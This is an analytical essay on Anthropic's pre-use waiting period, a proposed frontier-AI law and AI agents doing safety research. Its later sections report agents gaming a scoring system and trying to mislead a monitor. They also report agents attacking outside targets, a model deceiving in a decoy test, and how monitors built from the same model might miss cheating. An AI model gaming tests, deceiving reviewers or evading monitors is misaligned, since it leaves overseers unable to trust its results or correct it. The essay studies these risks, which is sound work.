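Safety researchers can start using the new model once Anthropic has approved it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. If training ends on 1 March and approval comes on 6 March, safety researchers have the model to themselves until 15 March, a head start of nine days. If approval takes two weeks, they have no head start. The approval step deals with the problem that came to light in August, because the company can check whether a model is safe to run before anyone experiments with it. But a more careful check takes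 longer, which makes the exemption less useful by shortening the head start.

The head start also benefits only people with access to unreleased models, which excludes university researchers unless Anthropic gives them access. Giving many outsiders a new model only for safety research would be hard, because the company would have to monitor how each of them used it.

Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments and admits that 14 days is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. He said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

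### The proposed law

The legal version would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helps to build another. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement.

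A company could evade the "much more capable" wording by training five models, each slightly better than the one before, and arguing that none was a big enough step to trigger the wait. To prevent this, the agency would need to measure improvement from the last model that had completed a wait, rather than the last one trained.

Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power. A cap weakens every year as algorithms improve, which is why MIRI's draft agreement had to restrict research as well. A capability threshold applies no matter how a company reaches it, so regulators would need no list of forbidden research, and safety researchers could develop new training methods without asking permission.

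The disadvantage is that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. To block training at a capability threshold, a regulator would have to rely on a forecast or stop the run partway through to test a checkpoint. The threshold also needs an agreed measure of capability, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a step towards one. Ordinary perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it could miss abilities that the model gains later through reinforcement learning.

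Measuring the matching improvement in safety would be even harder. If regulators chose benchmarks on which more capable models generally score higher, a company could meet the requirement just by training the larger model that the regulators were trying to control.

Three other principles would support the wait and the thresholds. Companies would assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company, much as supervisors do in some banks.

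Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. Lotz reported that it would limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence. According to Diario TI, it would rely on standards agreed between companies and give government no specific role. A company that wanted a broad definition of safety work could more easily get one from its competitors than from a government agency.

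### Who decides what counts as safety work

During the 14 days, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects to this, and adds that Amodei mentions nobody who checks the wait, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. It compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives his coding agents, one of which twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. Anthropic's staff are more likely than a coding agent to follow the rule, but they would also have to classify projects honestly, even ones they were keen to begin.

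Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which projects count as safety work. Embedded evaluators are the best candidates, because they could ask researchers about a project and look at the code. The blogger thezvi calls the commitment to admit them excellent but says that the companies haven't granted the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. When the evaluator METR reported on Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even if an evaluator classified a project correctly, then, outsiders might not be able to confirm it.

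Some projects are easy to classify. Asking the new model to design a faster architecture is capabilities research, and testing whether it lies to its users is safety research. RLHF is harder to classify because it advanced both safety and capabilities.

Repairing training environments is a more current example. Suppose a coding task gives full marks to any program that passes ten tests, and models have learned to write programs that recognise those tests but don't otherwise work. A researcher uses the new model to find thousands of such tasks and add tests that can't be gamed. The next model will cheat less, which is the safety benefit, but it will also have had much better practice at writing programs that work. Anthropic could honestly call this alignment work, even though a rival could fairly describe it as an improvement to the training data.

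The evaluator could classify the repair in several ways:

- By its purpose. The ban covers research "aimed at" greater capability, so the repair would be exempt if the researcher wanted a more honest model. This is quick to apply, but another team could propose the identical project for the opposite reason.
- By its effect. The evaluator would compare a model trained on the repaired tasks with one trained on the originals, as in Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. That is better evidence, but getting it could easily take longer than 14 days.
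- By where the results go. The researcher could do the repair at once but couldn't use the new tasks to train a frontier model until the wait ended.

The last option looks the most practical for a short wait, because an evaluator can check computer records to see whether a dataset entered a training run, without guessing anyone's motives. But this option wouldn't stop a researcher from remembering a useful idea, and with a long wait it would keep real safety improvements out of the next model. If AI systems do the safety research, even the software they write to run their experiments may be useful for capabilities research.

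With a 14-day wait, a capabilities project that wrongly gets the exemption starts only two weeks early, and a safety project that wrongly misses it starts only two weeks late. With a 90-day wait, both errors are more than six times as long, and the temptation to relabel a project as safety work is greater. Anthropic's experiment could therefore go smoothly and still reveal little about how well the exemption would work under the law.

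### How much time a wait adds

Suppose a company needs 90 days of research to get from one model to the next, and all that research would normally use the newest model. If capabilities research stopped completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would add 14/90, or about 16%, to the cycle. A 60-day wait would add about 67%, and a 90-day wait would double the cycle.

These are upper limits, because researchers can carry on with older models. If they work at a fraction $v$ of their normal speed during a wait of $W$ days, and the cycle normally takes $T$ days, the wait lengthens it by

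$$\frac{(1-v)W}{T},$$

as long as they don't finish before the wait ends.

METR's November findings suggest a rough value for $v$. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without that extra help the pace would be 1.2, or 60% of the present one. Researchers who had to use the previous model would lose only part of the help, so $v$ is probably above 0.6. This estimate is very loose because METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times.

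| Wait | Added to a 90-day cycle if capabilities research stops | Added if it continues at 60% of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 6% |
| 60 days | 67% | 27% |
| 90 days | 100% | 40% |

Anthropic's own wait therefore probably adds a few days to each cycle. The proposed law would noticeably slow development, but on these assumptions it wouldn't halve the pace.

The wait matters much more if AI systems take over the research. People and older models would then contribute little, so $v$ would be close to 0, and the cycle may also get shorter. A 14-day wait would add 47% to a 30-day cycle, and a 60-day wait would triple it. However fast the research became, a company that needed each new model to build the next could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, and four to six with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor,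 which is fair because the wait has little effect at present speeds and slows research most when it would otherwise accelerate out of control.

### Are the measures too weak?

In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining a year would take four to six model generations under the proposed law and 26 under Anthropic's rule. If research continued at 60% of normal speed during the waits, it would take 10 to 15 generations under the law.

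thezvi thinks that Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate" in general. He supports the proposed risk assessments and tests but doubts that they would have much force, since a company that wanted to could write a report that satisfied the law without taking the exercise seriously. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy as the real one. An exemption for safety work would be open to the same treatment, with one description of a project for the regulator and another for the team. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or how the company would find out if he were wrong. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop in that case.

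Amodei responds to the charge of weakness by saying that the voluntary measures are first steps, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also calls six weeks substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both points are reasonable and explain why one company can't do much more alone, but the measures are still too weak for the danger he described, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

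### Do they protect the companies already in front?

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei answers that the law would cover only frontier companies, not smaller ones. That protects a start-up that builds products on existing models, but not one trying to reach the frontier. Tech Trenches argues that such a company would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as Anthropic with a fraction of the money.

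The fixed costs of tests and evaluators would favour rich companies, but lawmakers could write the waiting period so that it helped competition. If it applied only to models that advance the whole field, as Anthropic's own rule does, the leader would have to wait while a challenger caught up. Challengers would also have to wait if it applied to any company whose new model was much better than its last one, and the leader would then keep more of its advantage.

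Anthropic's lobbying provides better evidence for suspicion. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that the company had been promoting in Washington. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would change that part, and Amodei's essay says that states should be free to go further in most areas. The essay's proposal is clearly stronger than the draft bill, but no bill yet contains its waiting period.

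Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious problem. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### Rivals keep releasing models

Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait while it delays its model. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how each week of restraint lets rivals win over customers, investors and researchers. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic itself had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the November essay. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

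Amodei proposes a law binding all American AI companies to address the competition between them. It would help with competition from Google but not from Chinese developers, and neither country's government seemed eager. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

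How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers didn't slow down and each wait shortened the lead by the full 60 to 90 days, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations of models. If US companies kept working at 60% of normal speed during each wait, it would last five to seven. Amodei wants to preserve the lead with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, which would slow Chinese capabilities research without any agreement. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if China would have to push the frontier forward itself instead of catching up with American models.

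## Safety research done by AI systems

Claude can now carry out some research itself, so during Anthropic's 14-day wait, safety researchers can use a new model to do research as well as study it. Belrose worried that a pause would leave safety researchers with no new models to examine. If AI systems do much of the research, a pause would also limit how capable those systems are. But the same systems can do capabilities research, so a company that has them must choose how to use them.

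### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research without a person directing each step. They built the agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters: flattery, jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, power-seeking, deception, inventing facts, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

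For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and reuse the code. A monitor, also built from Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

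The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.85 has closed 75% of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalises a method that does poorly on one of them. For example, results of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

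According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, who had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

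Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person submitted a method without being able to test and revise it, while the agents tried about 150 and kept the best. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about 3 points, the winner would look roughly 8 points better than it was. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

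The study is more convincing evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. Chen and colleagues interpret it this way. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processor, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results. That suggests they needed little guidance on these problems, though they had all read a survey of earlier human work. On flattery, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

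The set-up counts against claim C, that safety work can go ahead without advancing capabilities. The scoring program disqualified methods that clearly lowered a model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but it accepted methods that raised them. More importantly, anyone could turn the system into an automated capabilities researcher by replacing the safety benchmarks with mathematics tests. In an existing benchmark, PostTrainBench, agents already train small language models to answer questions better. Anthropic has published the code for its system, so anyone can use it, not only safety researchers.

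### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running the same model, Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question, which is close to alignment research, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate funds for graphics processors.

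The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but had no part in the research. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. Both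 agents spent less than half of their model budget.

The agents' work did contain some interesting findings. For instance, the agent studying personas found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't produce emergent misalignment.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were low enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the overall judgment, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

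Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Chen and colleagues defined success in advance, while the agents in the other study had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar pattern inside the company, where Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in choosing goals.

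### How far AI already does AI research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads" and can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

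Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The exact figure therefore deserves little confidence, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter.

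METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which agents do best.

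Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They may have exaggerated, but a large gain for individuals can also coexist with a small one for the company. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $g$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

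$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/g}.$$

With $g = 12$, AI would have to speed up only 55% of the work to double the overall pace. The other 45% would then take up most of the time. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

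### Which research AI speeds up first

Many people expect AI to automate capabilities research before safety research, because AI agents do well on tasks with clear scores and capabilities results are easier to check. An engineer who makes training cheaper can measure the saving, but a researcher who thinks she has made a model honest has to rule out the possibility that it has only learned to pass her tests.

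One forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the quality of feedback and the need for original ideas. A higher score meant that the forecaster expected AI to speed up the area more easily. Capabilities research averaged 6.4 and safety research 5.2. Software that helps models act as agents scored highest, at 7.4, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.0. But work on control (5.8) and dangerous-capability tests (5.9) scored higher than improvements to pretraining (5.4), which depend more on scarce computing power than on labour.

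The scores combine one person's judgement with ratings from language models, so the decimals mean little. They are more useful for showing that the predicted order depends mainly on whether safety researchers can get feedback as clear as capabilities researchers get. Without the factor for feedback quality, the averages are nearly equal, at 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety.

AI agents could find methods that worked on the ten failures Chen and colleagues chose. But people had already built benchmarks for those failures, and agents that trained against only one benchmark didn't find methods that worked more widely. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark at all. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make every test slow and expensive. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability.

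Capabilities researchers will face some of the same delay. If a model can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether its successor is better at long tasks also takes a long time. They can avoid this delay in pretraining, where they can measure progress quickly using perplexity, and when they make an existing model cheaper to run. In other areas they may lose much of their advantage.

Anthropic's use of computing power is slight evidence that safety research isn't falling behind in its use of AI agents. In one week of July, safety received about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. However, capabilities research includes very large training runs, which could lower safety's share of the total even if both fields used agents equally. Raj's *AI is now building AI* also reports the company's caution that safety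 research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as frontier training.

On balance, capabilities research probably speeds up first, at least where progress depends on well-specified experiments. Suppose AI makes 90% of capabilities work and 50% of safety work ten times faster. By the formula above, capabilities research would go 5.3 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times. Waiting for AI to automate safety research would then mean a period in which the gap between the two grew.

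### The case for a late pause

Others conclude the opposite, that a slowdown should come late. If AI systems will do most of the safety research during a pause, each month of the pause is more useful once those systems are good at research. An early pause would use limited political support on months when people still did most of the work.

One advocate illustrated this with three imaginary generations of AI, each faster at research than the last but more likely to cause a catastrophe. The first two columns are the advocate's guesses, and the last three follow from them.

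| Speed of research | Risk of catastrophe per year | Normal research done in one year | Time to do 40 years' research | Risk over that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 0.2% | 10 years | 4 years | 0.8% |
| 20 times normal | 1% | 20 years | 2 years | 2% |
| 40 times normal | 5% | 40 years | 1 year | 5% |

In a one-year pause, the strongest system does four times as much research as the weakest. The weakest could do the same amount in four years, at less than a sixth of the risk, so the case for a late pause depends on pauses being hard to prolong. The advocate thinks they are, and would prefer one well-managed year to three badly managed ones. Managing a pause well would mean choosing the right level of AI to rely on and putting most resources into safety.

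The case also requires systems to become useful for research before they become dangerous. One critic thought a system that could double the speed of the relevant safety research might already be too dangerous. The advocate replied that research skills were improving faster than misbehaviour. Events in 2026 don't fit that reply well. OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets in the same month that Kirgis and colleagues reported agents failing at open-ended research. But newer models haven't consistently behaved worse. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's decoy test, while the later GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive.

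Chen and colleagues tested whether a weaker system can help align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for the prospect of using current models to help align the next generation. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same automated audit that was used to measure its success, and the audit covered only ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

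### Can people trust the results?

A misaligned system might sabotage the research meant to correct it. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main study, or 2.4%, for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten cases it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods was reported as one of the best.

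Opus 4.8 powered both the research agents and the monitor that confirmed the cheating, so the monitor may have missed some of the same things as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts to cheat, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning. A future model might not reveal them, and these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could fail even if no system is scheming. Much alignment work has no clear test of success, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor people notice. A company would then be confident in a model that was not aligned.

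Small error rates matter when an argument rests on many results. If a safety case needs 30 automated findings, each with a 2% chance of a hidden flaw, there is a 45% chance that at least one is flawed ($1 - 0.98^{30}$). Having more copies of the same model check the findings may not help much, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

The ten-failure study is a poor guide to harder problems. In that study, an independent score determined whether each method worked, which also made the task comparatively safe to automate. No such score exists for the research that people would most like to hand over to AI during a pause, such as how to supervise systems smarter than humans.

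### Keeping the best model fixed

Companies could take account of both arguments if they stopped making their best existing model more capable and assigned it mainly to safety research. They would still have a strong automated researcher, but would not let it build a stronger successor. Anthropic's wait does a little of this for two weeks.

The arrangement would require a large transfer of computing power. If a company raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 6% to 60%, that research would have ten times as much. Even if research output grew only with the square root of computing power, output would roughly triple.

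Safety research done by AI systems would also require people to direct and check the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment already has far more exciting research directions than researchers. At Anthropic, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* More agents would add little if they all waited for the same few experts. Capabilities researchers could do some of the directing and checking, since a slowdown in development would leave them with less of their usual work.

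Someone would have to confirm that the agents were doing safety research. Automation makes this easier in one way, because agents leave records. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, and an online monitor checked every action before it happened. An outside evaluator could use similar records to see which projects got the computing power. But with more than a billion agent decisions a month, the evaluator would need AI to sort the records and people to check a sample. Some projects, such as repairing training tasks, would still be as hard to classify as safety research or general development as they are now.

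Keeping a model's weights fixed wouldn't stop it from becoming more capable either, because better tools, instructions and ways of organising many agents can still improve its abilities. The forecast above rated this kind of software as the easiest research to speed up, and safety researchers would want those improvements too. A rule would therefore have to limit what the whole system could do, with regular tests to enforce the limit.

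The companies would need strong enough security to contain the model and stop anyone from stealing it. As with any slowdown, most or all of the leading developers would have to take part.

People using AI systems for safety research would need to choose a model that was useful enough for the research and safe enough to run. They could start it on tasks with clear tests, then give it a wider range of tasks as monitoring improved. If the research succeeded, it might justify moving to a more capable model and repeating the process. That decision would rest partly on evidence the current model had produced, so people would need to check that evidence especially carefully.
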